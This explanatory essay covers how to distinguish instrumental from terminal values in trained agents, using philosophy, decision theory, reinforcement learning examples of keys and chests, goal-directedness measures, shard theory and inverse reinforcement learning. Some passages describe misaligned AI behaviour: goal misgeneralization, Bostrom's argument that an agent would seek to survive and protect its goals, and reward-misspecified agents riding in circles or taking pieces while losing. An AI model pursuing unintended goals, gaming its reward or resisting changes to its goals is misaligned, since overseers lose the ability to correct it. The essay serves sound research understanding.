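# Distinguishing instrumental from terminal values in agents without explicit utility functions

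## What do "instrumental" and "terminal" mean?

An instrumental value is something an agent wants because it leads to something else the agent values. A terminal value is something the agent wants for its own sake; philosophers also call it a final value, an intrinsic value, or an end. Money is the usual example of an instrumental value, and happiness of a terminal one. The distinction goes back at least to Aristotle, and moral philosophers, decision theorists and AI researchers all use it. It also helps predict what an agent will do. An agent that wants something only as a means should drop it when the end is out of reach or a better means turns up, but those changes give an agent that wants it for its own sake no reason to stop.

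The distinction between instrumental and terminal values is exact for an agent whose choices maximise the expected value of a utility function written by its designer. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. The agent's terminal values are the features of outcomes that determine this number, and anything else it pursues is instrumental. Most current AI systems have no such rule. They are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted during training. Researchers dispute whether the values of such a system, if it has any, divide into means and ends at all.

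*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) starts with someone who wants chocolate and puts their car keys in their pocket so they can drive to the supermarket to get some. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate, so they take the keys out again and order a chocolate pizza. They still want chocolate, but they no longer want the keys, which they wanted only as a way to get it.

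People use the same word for both kinds of value when they say they "want" the keys and "want" the chocolate. Repeatedly asking why can reveal the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives an example in which helping people is good because it is good that they have what they need, and that is good because it pleases them. Eventually, the only answer left is that it just is good. The entry argues that the chain must stop somewhere because derivative goodness must ultimately come from something whose goodness is not derivative. It also notes that the pragmatist John Dewey held that an end in one context is a means in another, and that Monroe Beardsley denied that derivative value requires any underived value.

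A person can value the same thing both instrumentally and terminally. The University of Hong Kong's teaching page *Intrinsic values* gives the example of someone who wants to own a dog as an end in itself and also for company. The same choice can also come from either kind of value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant observes. If she likes the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

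### Wanting a thing for itself, and its being good in itself

Calling a thing's value "intrinsic" can mean that somebody values it as an end, or that its goodness comes from itself rather than from another source. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard's *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983) separates these meanings. It contrasts "final" with "instrumental" to describe how somebody values a thing, and "intrinsic" with "extrinsic" to describe where the thing's goodness comes from. The familiar contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value takes one term from each pair.

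How someone values a thing can differ from the value it actually has. In *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton 2007), a miser values money for its own sake although money is good only for what it buys, and a child values a tattered teddy bear for its own sake although the bear has no value at all. Langton also defines valuing a thing instrumentally as valuing it for its effects. Valuing it "for the sake of something else" is too broad a definition, because a man may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage without valuing it as a tool for anything. A thing can also be useful without anyone valuing it. Penicillin had instrumental value for millennia before anybody knew what it could do.

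Pakaluk, in *Distinguished Distinctions* (2007), thought something had gone wrong in Korsgaard's scheme because it defines one contrast by our attitudes and the other by the things themselves. This mismatch is convenient for studying agents, because we can keep the contrast based on attitudes and drop the other. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines a machine whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Counting sand would be that machine's terminal value even if everyone else thought it pointless. Whether counting sand is good is an ethical question that we couldn't settle by inspecting the machine.

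One of Korsgaard's cases does complicate the distinction for agents, though. She observes that people who want a mink coat don't want it only for warmth, since they would not swap it for a warmer plastic parka. Yet nobody would care about coats if humans did not feel cold. She concludes that people value some instruments, such as enamelled frying pans, for their own sakes, but on condition that they are useful. In *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Tucker replies that this cannot be right. If the coat has final value because it is useful, and its usefulness has value because warmth does, then the coat's value derives from warmth, and derived value is not final. He calls the coat's value sentimental instead.

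Tucker's argument is about what is worth valuing, so it does not rule out a creature that actually wants a tool for its own sake, but only while the tool works. Such a creature would behave much like one that wanted the tool as a means.

### Utilities and expected utilities

Yudkowsky points out that a terminal value can still depend on consequences. A man may want to save his sister's life for its own sake, but refrain if saving her would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. His wish is conditional on the consequences even though it is not a means to anything else. A definition therefore fails if it says that terminal values are desirable whatever follows from them and instrumental values are desirable only because of what follows.

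Decision theory gets round the problem by attaching numbers to different kinds of thing. Yudkowsky's version has four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function from outcomes to numbers, and a table of how probable each outcome is given each action. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

EU(*a*) = sum over outcomes *o* of U(*o*) × P(*o* | *a*).

Suppose the sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't. Giving penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has 0.3. If the brother comes to believe that penicillin makes pneumonia worse, and the two probabilities are swapped, the expected utility of giving the drug falls to 0.3 and that of withholding it rises to 0.9. The utilities of her living and dying are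 still 1 and 0. We can therefore define an action's instrumental value as its expected utility, which changes with the agent's beliefs. Terminal value belongs to outcomes and stays the same when those beliefs change.

Keeping the two numbers apart also shows why some arguments fail. A cynic claims that a mother who helps her son only ever wants her own happiness. When someone objects that mothers have died to save their sons, the cynic answers that such a mother must have attached great importance to the decision. That answer is about how highly she rated the act, but the cynic's claim was about which futures she wanted to bring about.

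A model this simple has no instrumental values for intermediate events, such as having penicillin in the bloodstream or keys in the pocket, because actions lead straight to outcomes. Instrumental values appear once the model represents how events cause other events. If some state B reliably leads to C, however B comes about, then an agent that wants C can plan with less work by first finding such a B and then finding an action that leads to it. On Yudkowsky's account, instrumental value in this setting is purely a shortcut for computing plans. An agent can store the result as a cached value, an estimate of how good a state or action is that it uses without working out the consequences again. The shortcut fails when B doesn't lead to C. A driver who needs to get into his car would not tear the door off with a steam shovel, although that would also get him in.

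The same causal picture explains the black hole case. Saving the sister has positive terminal value, losing the Earth has a far larger negative terminal value, and the man adds the two. According to a short explainer on LessWrong, a discussion site, one can assess terminal value at a single event, but instrumental value depends on the event's expected future, so instrumental values should not be summed. The keys, the drive and the open shop all get their value from the same bar of chocolate, and adding their values would count the chocolate more than once.

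Bostrom applies the distinction to advanced artificial agents under the names "final" and "instrumental" goals. An agent may place no final value on its own survival and still try to survive, because it can do more for a future goal if it is around to pursue it. He expects such an agent to replace its subgoals routinely as it learns more, but to have a reason to protect its final goals, since a future self with other goals would not serve the present ones. He allows exceptions. An agent might make honouring its commitments a final goal so that others will trust it, or discard a part of its utility function that takes more resources to store than its likely usefulness justifies. Final goals can therefore change for instrumental reasons, but learning which means work should not by itself change what the agent ultimately wants.

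All of this assumes that somebody can point to the utility function.

### Reward and value in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, has its own version of the distinction. At each step the agent is in a *state*, which is the information about its situation that is relevant to its choice. It takes an *action*, moves to a new state and receives a *reward*, the number assigned to that step in training. Its *policy* is the mapping from states to actions that it follows. The aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

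Reward that comes later usually counts for less. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a handbook chapter, defines the discounted return from time *t* as

r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, is at least 0 and less than 1. The very next reward counts in full. With γ at 0 the agent is concerned with nothing beyond it, and as γ approaches 1 the agent becomes more far-sighted. The *value function* gives, for each state, the discounted return the agent can expect from that state onward.

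A small example shows how reward and value differ. An agent starts at S, moves to a key K and then to a chest C, which it can open only with the key. Picking up the key gives no reward, while opening the chest gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Reward for getting there | Value from there on |
|---|---|---|
| S, the start | none | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| K, holding the key | 0 | 10 |
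| C, chest open | 10 | 0 |

The key's reward is 0, but the value of holding it is 10 because the next step brings a reward of 10, undiscounted. The start is one step further back, so its value is discounted to 9. The open chest has a value of 0 because its reward has already been received and no more follow. Some definitions include a state's own reward in its value, which would shift these figures by one step. Adding the 10 and the 9 would be double counting, since both come from the same chest's reward.

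The value of the key also depends on the rest of the world and on the agent. Holding the key would be worth 0 if the chest were empty and 20 if the prize were doubled. It would be worth 5 if the agent's policy were to open the chest only half the time and otherwise give up. The key's own reward is 0 in all these cases.

In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Sutton and Barto describe rewards as primary and values as secondary, because values are predictions of reward. They add that an agent should still choose actions by value, because that gets it the most reward in the long run. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they recommend rewarding a chess program for winning and not for taking pieces, since a program rewarded for captures might find a way to take pieces and still lose the game. Marklund and colleagues explicitly apply the distinction between reward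 and value to a human's goals. The reward function expresses the terminal goals, and a state with high value but little reward of its own is an instrumental goal.

A value function therefore mixes instrumental and terminal value. Suppose that in a second world, picking up the key gives a reward of 4.5 and opening the chest gives 5. The start is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, but half of that now comes from the key itself, so nobody could distinguish the two worlds from the 9 alone. Someone who also knows the value of K, the discount factor and the fact that S leads to K can find the reward for reaching the key by subtraction: 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 in the first world, and 9 − 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 in the second.

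### What a trained network leaves out

A natural conclusion is that a trained agent's terminal values are whatever its reward function rewarded. *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry by JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek last updated in 2014, takes roughly this view of a general AI with a utility or reward function, but adds that the concept is "not usefully applicable" to every AI.

The reward function, however, is not part of the agent. Sutton and Barto always place the computation of reward outside it, because reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. When they say that all reinforcement learning agents have explicit goals, they are describing the problem the designer has set. They also warn readers to keep the problem separate from the methods for solving it, and a trained network is the product of such a method. During training, reward made some changes to the network's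 weights more likely than others. Once training is over, developers can switch the reward off and the network will act as before. The weights may contain a record of what earned reward, a list of ends or a procedure for planning, but training does not guarantee any of these, and how much of this they contain depends partly on the kind of network.

The simplest kind of network takes in a description of the situation and returns only a probability for each move. In the key and chest world, it just has to go to the key at S and to the chest at K, which a two-line table could also do. It need not contain the number 10 or any link from the key to the chest. Sutton and Barto note that a policy is enough to determine behaviour and that a model of the environment is optional. Value estimates are optional too. Evolutionary methods work without them by trying out many fixed policies, keeping those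 that collect the most reward, and varying them at random for the next round.

Other networks have a second output, the *critic*, which learns to estimate value. Here it would learn to output about 9 at S and about 10 at K. During training, these estimates help determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, and the policy shifts accordingly. An investigator can at least read the estimates, but they combine instrumental and terminal value. Separating the two by subtraction requires knowing which state follows which, and the network may not represent that. In the usual design, the critic also doesn't affect what the agent does after training. If it is removed then, the agent still takes the same path to the same chest. A high estimate for the key is therefore not clear evidence that the agent itself values the key.

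Language models have a more complicated training history. A model first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a large body of text. This stage doesn't reward any state of the world. But the text often describes people fetching keys to open things, and a model that predicts such passages well has probably learned a good deal about what leads to what and what people want. The model is then trained on feedback. In a common method, people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a second model to predict their preferences, and that model's scores serve as the reward for further training. This reward is an estimate, and a doubtful one for this purpose because, as Marklund and colleagues point out, people often choose based partly on what will follow, so a reward learned from their choices can already contain value. Any ends the finished model has could come from the text, the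 feedback or both. The model can also explain fluently that one needs the key to open the chest, whether or not that explanation describes anything that drives its own choices.

Suppose a trained network walks to the key, picks it up and opens the chest. It may seek the key because it represents the key as leading to the chest. It may instead be drawn to keys and, separately, to chests. This is roughly how shard theory describes values, as learned influences on decisions that are each active only in certain contexts. Or the network may have only a pair of trained responses, which could hardly be called values. The path and the reward of 10 are the same in all three cases. What fact about the network would make the chest, or the key, one of its terminal values?

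## When can a trained network be said to value anything?

We can sort an agent's values into means and ends only if it has values. Suppose developers train an agent in mazes that contain keys and chests, and reward it only for opening chests. In a new maze, it walks to every key it can reach. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that behaves much like this. Some researchers would say that it has the goal of collecting keys, because that description predicts what it does. Others would look inside the network for something that training has strengthened and that now steers the agent towards keys. A sceptic would say that the agent values nothing and just has a habit of walking to keys.

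### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can explain the same system in more than one way. We can take the *physical stance* and predict its behavior from its physical makeup and the laws of physics, or we can take the *intentional stance*, treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and working out what such an agent would do. On his view, we are justified in saying that a system has desires when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

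*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-based and mechanical descriptions of several systems. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. On this view, a network that only maps positions to moves can have a goal, even if nothing inside it represents winning.

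Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* chooses actions that do well by some utility function, with occasional mistakes. The method works out how probable the observed behaviour would be if a device had produced it, averaged over many possible devices, and does the same for agents with many possible goals. If we start out thinking that the two are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

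P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

One test compared the two explanations on a small grid with four coloured balloons. A device chose its next move from its last move and the kind of square in front of it, while an agent aimed for one of the balloons. The device explanation divides its probability among about 280 trillion possible devices, and the agent explanation among only four goals, so the agent explanation wins if one of the goals fits the behaviour well. When the system went straight to a balloon, its path was over 900 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. Even a system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was classed as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. The device explanation won easily when the system ran in circles or followed the walls.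 The rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" explains what a wall-follower does, so there is no need to say that it wants to avoid walls.

The result depends on which kinds of agents we allow. In one run, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device explanation did better than the agent explanation if agents had to keep a single goal, but much worse if they could switch goals.

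Langosco and colleagues use this method to define goal misgeneralization, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for in training. They say it occurs when the reward is low but the agent explanation still fits the behaviour better than the device explanation. In a grid where any open square could be the goal, the method gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that kept going to the goal's old location. It gave 0.07 to a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. They warn that sensible prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

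The agent that walks to every key would probably count as having a goal, provided that "collect keys" is on the list of candidates and the mazes are too varied for a simple rule to explain its behaviour equally well. But this doesn't make keys a terminal value. In the original world, an agent that wants only the chest would walk from S to K to C, and so would one that wants the key and then switches to wanting the chest once it has it. Orseau and colleagues' method would slightly favour the first explanation because it applies a small penalty for switching, but that penalty is an assumption about agents in general, not evidence about this one.

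### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they give a score for how well a posited goal predicts behaviour. Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. They first posit a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse with this goal might be good or bad at pursuing it, so for each level of success they find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. They then pick whichever of these behaviours best predicts the real mouse, which here is the one that goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus what a coin flip would get:

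0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. Multiplying the utilities by ten does not change these scores. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the mouse's record with cheese is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

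If investigators don't know the utility function, they can choose the features it might depend on and take the highest score that any utility function over those features achieves. Any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score when the features are its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it outputs would be uninformative. If the investigators leave out what the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. The search can also find a narrower goal than the one used in training. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the rewarded area of a grid from one square to as many as four. The best policy always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so a utility function that counted only those squares predicted its behavior better than the real reward did.

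They also prove that if an agent's decisions can affect a target only through something in between, the agent scores at least as high for the thing in between as for the target. Suppose S has two exits and the agent always takes the one that leads to the key. That first move affects the chest only by determining whether the agent gets the key, and the agent scores 0.69 for both. MacDermott and colleagues call the key in such a case a "pseudo-terminal goal". By this measure, an agent that needs the key in every situation looks the same as one that wants it for its own sake.

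*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker criterion. It calls a model's behaviour *consistent with a goal* in a given setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. The definition explicitly does not require an internal representation of the goal or a desire to pursue it. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that collected shields while monsters were about fitted both "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters". The walk from S to K to C is likewise consistent with fetching keys and with opening chests. The definition is enough for the paper's purpose of recognising when a system is competently doing the wrong thing, but it does not distinguish means from ends, because any task the agent performs well counts as a goal.

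### Values as influences that reward has strengthened

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of human values, treats a value as something inside the agent. It calls these context-dependent values "shards". *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives an example of how reinforcement forms one. When a friend's smile triggers reward in a person's brain, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Similar thoughts then come more easily in similar situations.

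Udell (2022) gives a more detailed story about a baby and a lollipop in *Shard Theory*. The baby's first movements are mostly random, but one of them eventually gets the lollipop into its mouth. The sugar triggers a reward, and a crude learning process strengthens whatever computations were active shortly before. One of these may have made the baby reach out when it saw a bright red disc. The baby is then more likely to reach the next time it sees one, and the tendency grows if it gets another lollipop. Crying can become part of the same shard if it brings lollipops close enough for the baby to see and grab. The learning process also strengthens random twitches that came just before the reward, but these become tics at most because they don't reliably lead to more reward.

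A simple shard of this kind is a response to something the baby sees. Larger shards can use a *world model*, an internal representation of what leads to what. In Pope and Turner's example, which the post *shard theory is it true for humans* retells, a baby who likes juice learns to grab at the pouch, then to move around to find it, and then to model where it might be. Several shards can be active at once. Pope and Turner describe this as a kind of bidding, in which each active shard makes some plans more likely and others less so, depending on where the world model predicts they will lead. If a child wants juice but also wants to please her mother, she may ask for the juice rather than snatch it from her brother, because both shards make asking more likely.

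An agent's behaviour can depend on which shards the situation activates. Udell's example is a person who alternates between avoiding bars and binge drinking. The person's other shards usually steer them away from alcohol, which keeps the drinking shard inactive, but that shard takes over when a drink is in sight. Udell thinks that if the shards negotiated perfectly with each other, the person would behave roughly as if maximising a single utility function.

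Although reward formed these values, they need not be about reward. The baby reaches in response to red discs because those are what it could detect, and it can do this without representing sugar or reward. Udell also argues that if people were after reward, far more of them would take heroin. They know how strong the reward would be, but they also foresee that the drug would create a craving that crowded out everything else they care about. This example supports the point less well than the baby's reaching does, because someone who wanted as much reward as possible over a lifetime would also have good reasons to avoid heroin.

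Shard theory allows two explanations of the agent that walks to every key. During training, the agent picked up a key before every chest it opened, so training probably strengthened whatever made it approach keys. If this produced a shard that responds to the sight of a key and ignores chests, the agent values keys independently of what they lead to, but only when it sees one. The agent might instead have a shard for chests that favours going to the key because the world model predicts that the key will open one. In that case the key is a means in the ordinary sense. We would have to know what the network computes to tell which explanation is right.

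The theory is speculative even for humans. Udell calls it a research programme and thinks it will probably not work out. He admits that it doesn't explain how people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older. It also has difficulty with rats starved of salt, which develop an appetite for very salty water and are drawn to signs of it. This behaviour is hard to explain by past reward. Its definition of a value is also very broad. Pope and Turner would count a taste for doughnuts as a value, and the simplest shards are hard to tell from reflexes.

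### Habits with no value attached

*Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) argues that much behaviour can be explained without values. It responds to a popular model in which habits depend on cached values, so that an animal keeps pressing a lever because it has stored a high estimate of what pressing is worth. In the paper's own model, repetition alone makes an action habitual. Each action has a strength in each situation, and taking the action moves its strength part of the way towards 1 and the strengths of the alternatives towards 0. If each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance, an action that starts at 0 has a strength of 0.1 after one repetition, 0.65 after ten and 0.88 after twenty.

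This rule doesn't include reward. A separate goal-directed system weighs outcomes and usually gets the animal to take the action at first, but after enough repetitions the habit can continue without that system. The model reproduces several standard laboratory findings about habits, including that well-trained animals keep working for food they no longer want.

On this account, the agent may simply have learned to step towards a key whenever it sees one. It would have no values to sort, and the key would be neither a means nor an end. The comparison with Miller and colleagues' model isn't exact, because repetition is enough in that model, while in reinforcement learning the reward determines which actions training strengthens. But both could produce a response to a situation with no estimate of what the response is worth. Orseau and colleagues' devices, which are tables of what to do in each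 context, have this form.

Under the intentional stance, an agent that only responds to its inputs can still be said to want things. AlphaGo's policy network only responds to positions, yet "it wants to win" predicts its moves. If an agent finds its way to keys through mazes it has never seen, "it wants keys" will predict its route better than any short list of responses. The disagreement is partly about whether flexible behaviour is enough for valuing something or whether the agent must also evaluate it in some way. Experiments can still rule out the simplest kind of habit, because an agent that has memorised a series of turns will get lost when the walls are moved.

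### Attributing goals since 2025

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. One of its technical objections to MacDermott and colleagues' measure is that if a maze has no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as possible. This objection isn't very damaging, because the measure gives such a mouse a score of 0. The paper's example with two mice is more serious, because each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

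Rajcic and Søgaard's main objection is about how finely we describe goals. A mouse running towards cheese might want that particular piece, any piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If it wants to stop being hungry, the cheese is only a means, so choosing between these descriptions involves deciding which values are terminal. They argue that any answer reflects how well a formal model fits the system, and that we choose the model. Orseau and colleagues had already accepted much of this when they called their probability subjective. A description that depends on our choice of model can still predict behaviour better than its rivals, which is all the intentional stance requires. But that dependence is a problem for anyone who wants a network's terminal values to be a fact about the network alone.

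Examining a network's internal activity doesn't necessarily settle whether it values anything. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a method by Xu and Rivera, who train a classifier to predict from this activity whether the network's training feedback was sparse or frequent. Xu and Rivera take sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness, so the classifier's results are evidence of goal-directedness only to the extent that this assumption holds.

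An agent may also have a goal and be bad at pursuing it. Everitt and colleagues therefore first measure what a system can do and then check how fully it uses those abilities on the task. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, look at what the system represents. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were worse than the best available, but three quarters of those went towards the key. In another grid, where two paths to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on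 it, the model picked up the key in about two thirds of runs.

We can predict nearly all of these moves by assuming that the model wants to reach the goal square, and a few more by assuming that it also likes keys somewhat. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games and does not always suppress this association in favour of its instructions. This could be a shard that activates when the model sees a key, or a habit with no value attached, and we can't tell which from the detours alone.

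To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers meant to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and roughly located the model and the goal. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on the map the probes recovered. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58% were correct on the recovered map, so many of the model's failures may have come from an imprecise map rather than a failure to value the goal.

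This is suggestive, but the moves fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the recovered map. When the researchers edited the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they edited every layer at once, at particular positions in the text. They have shown that the model contains information about the goal's location, but not yet how it uses that information. They also probed only for walls, open squares, the model's own position and the goal. Calling the key a means would require evidence that the model represents the key as leading to the door.

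## Can behaviour alone show which values are terminal?

Watching an agent in one setting cannot show which of its values are terminal, because an agent that wants only the chest and one that also wants the key for its own sake could both walk from S to K to C.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that infers from an agent's behaviour a reward function that would explain it. Here the reward function represents the agent's own goals, which may differ from what its developers rewarded in training. In the usual starting case, the observer knows how the environment works and what the agent would do in every state, and assumes that this behaviour is the best policy for some reward function. Even with this much information, many reward functions fit. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good.

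### Different rewards, same choices

Researchers discovered part of the ambiguity through a practical problem. Agents learn slowly when reward is rare, so developers often add smaller rewards along the way, but these can produce unwanted behaviour. The slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe an attempt to teach an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. The researchers rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

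Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that never changes which policy is best. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. Moving to a state with a higher potential usually pays and moving back costs, so going round in circles earns nothing. This is called *potential-based shaping*. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can change the best policy, unless we know something more about the environment.

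Suppose the key has a potential of 5 and the start and the open chest have a potential of 0. The rewards in the key and chest world become

- S to K: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5
- K to C: 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5

As in the earlier example with these two rewards, the total from the start is still 9. But here the 4.5 that the agent gets on reaching the key is cancelled one step later, when 5 is deducted, which is worth 4.5 from the start. On a longer path, the potential of every state along the way cancels out in the same way. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is the same whatever the agent does next, so the ranking of its options doesn't change.

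If we raise the key's potential to 10, taking the key gives a reward of 9 and opening the chest gives 0. The agent still opens the chest, because holding the key now carries a penalty of 1 per step and opening the chest ends it. On this description, the agent values taking the key and opens the chest only to get rid of it, and its path is consistent with that.

If the potential is 5 again but the chest is removed, taking the key still gives a reward of 4.5, but each further step of holding it gives 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. Holding it forever is worth −0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5 from K, or −4.5 from the start. Adding the 4.5 for taking the key gives a total of 0. The agent also gets 0 by staying where it is, so it is indifferent to the key. An agent rewarded only for opening the chest would be indifferent too.

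A third agent gets a bonus of 4.5 for picking up the key and 5 for opening the chest, with no penalty for holding the key. It takes the same path as the others when the chest is there, but it still goes to get the key when the chest is gone.

| What the agent is rewarded for | Total from S, with the chest | Total from S for taking and keeping the key, without the chest |
|---|---|---|
| Chest 10 | 9 | 0 |
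| Key 4.5, chest 5, holding the key −0.5 a step | 9 | 0 |
| Key 4.5, chest 5 | 9 | 4.5 |

An indifferent agent might pick up the key anyway, so an experimenter should attach a small penalty to fetching it. If the penalty is 1, the first two agents will leave the key alone and the third will still come out 3.5 ahead. The length of the trial also matters. If the second agent expected the trial to end once it had the key, it would gain its 4.5 with no later loss to offset it, and would fetch the key as the third does.

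The first two agents have the same best policies in every environment made up of these states, as long as they discount at 0.9 and the future is open-ended. No choice could show that the second agent wants the key for its own sake, so it seems reasonable to say that the key is only a means for both. Their rewards differ only in timing, but that difference could still mislead someone who looked inside the agent. Klassen notes that shaping lowers the value of each state by exactly that state's potential, so a critic trained on the second agent's rewards would learn to output 5 at the key instead of 10.

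### When we don't know how the agent plans

So far we have assumed that the agent makes the best choices for its rewards. People and trained networks often don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer from behaviour if we don't know how well the agent plans. They split an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy, and they assume the observer sees only the policy.

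Suppose a short-sighted agent considers only its next reward, and gets 1 for taking a key and 1 for opening a chest. It takes the key at S and opens the chest at K because each is the best option available at the time. A far-sighted agent that wants only the chest makes the same two moves. The key is a means to the chest for the far-sighted agent, but it can't be for the short-sighted agent, which doesn't consider the chest when it takes the key.

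Removing the chest may not tell them apart. The short-sighted agent should still take the key, but if the agent leaves it, we could say that it is short-sighted and likes keys only when a chest is present. That preference would be odd, but not much odder than Korsgaard's example of people valuing frying pans for their own sakes on condition that the pans are useful. A reward function can depend on anything about the situation, so we can fit each new observation by adding another condition.

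Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always does what the agent was seen to do. In a less trivial example, an agent that hates chests but always picks the action it considers worst would also walk from S to K to C. Watching an agent in more environments therefore won't necessarily show which values are terminal.

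Preferring simpler explanations does little to show which values an agent has. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward function. A program that contains the simplest pair fitting the behaviour can run that planner on that reward function to get the policy. A few more lines can define a new reward function, which gives a reward of 1 for whatever action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and a new planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The short-sighted explanation is therefore never much longer than the simplest one. Reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner also takes hardly any extra code, so "seeks chests skilfully" and "avoids chests hopelessly" are about equally simple.

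They go further and argue that a sensible account of a human being is probably more complex than these degenerate ones, because it would have to include every bias and its size. In anchoring experiments, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, which they support with examples but do not prove.

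The proven part also has limits. The length of an explanation depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. In a world as small as the key and chest, the far-sighted explanation is already very short, so comparing explanations by simplicity would give a near tie rather than the wrong answer.

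The short-sighted rival is also suspect, because its description stays short across many environments only if its reward function works out the best route to the chest and rewards each step along it. This moves the planning from the planner into the reward function without removing it. Behaviour doesn't show where the planning takes place, so the natural conclusion that such an agent wants the chest after all rests on a claim about what the agent computes.

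People can judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these *normative assumptions*, as they call them. Someone who watches a stranger fetch a key and open a chest assumes that adults rarely collect keys for fun and can plan two steps ahead. Those assumptions are good ones for adults, but we have much less reason to make them about a network trained only in mazes full of keys.

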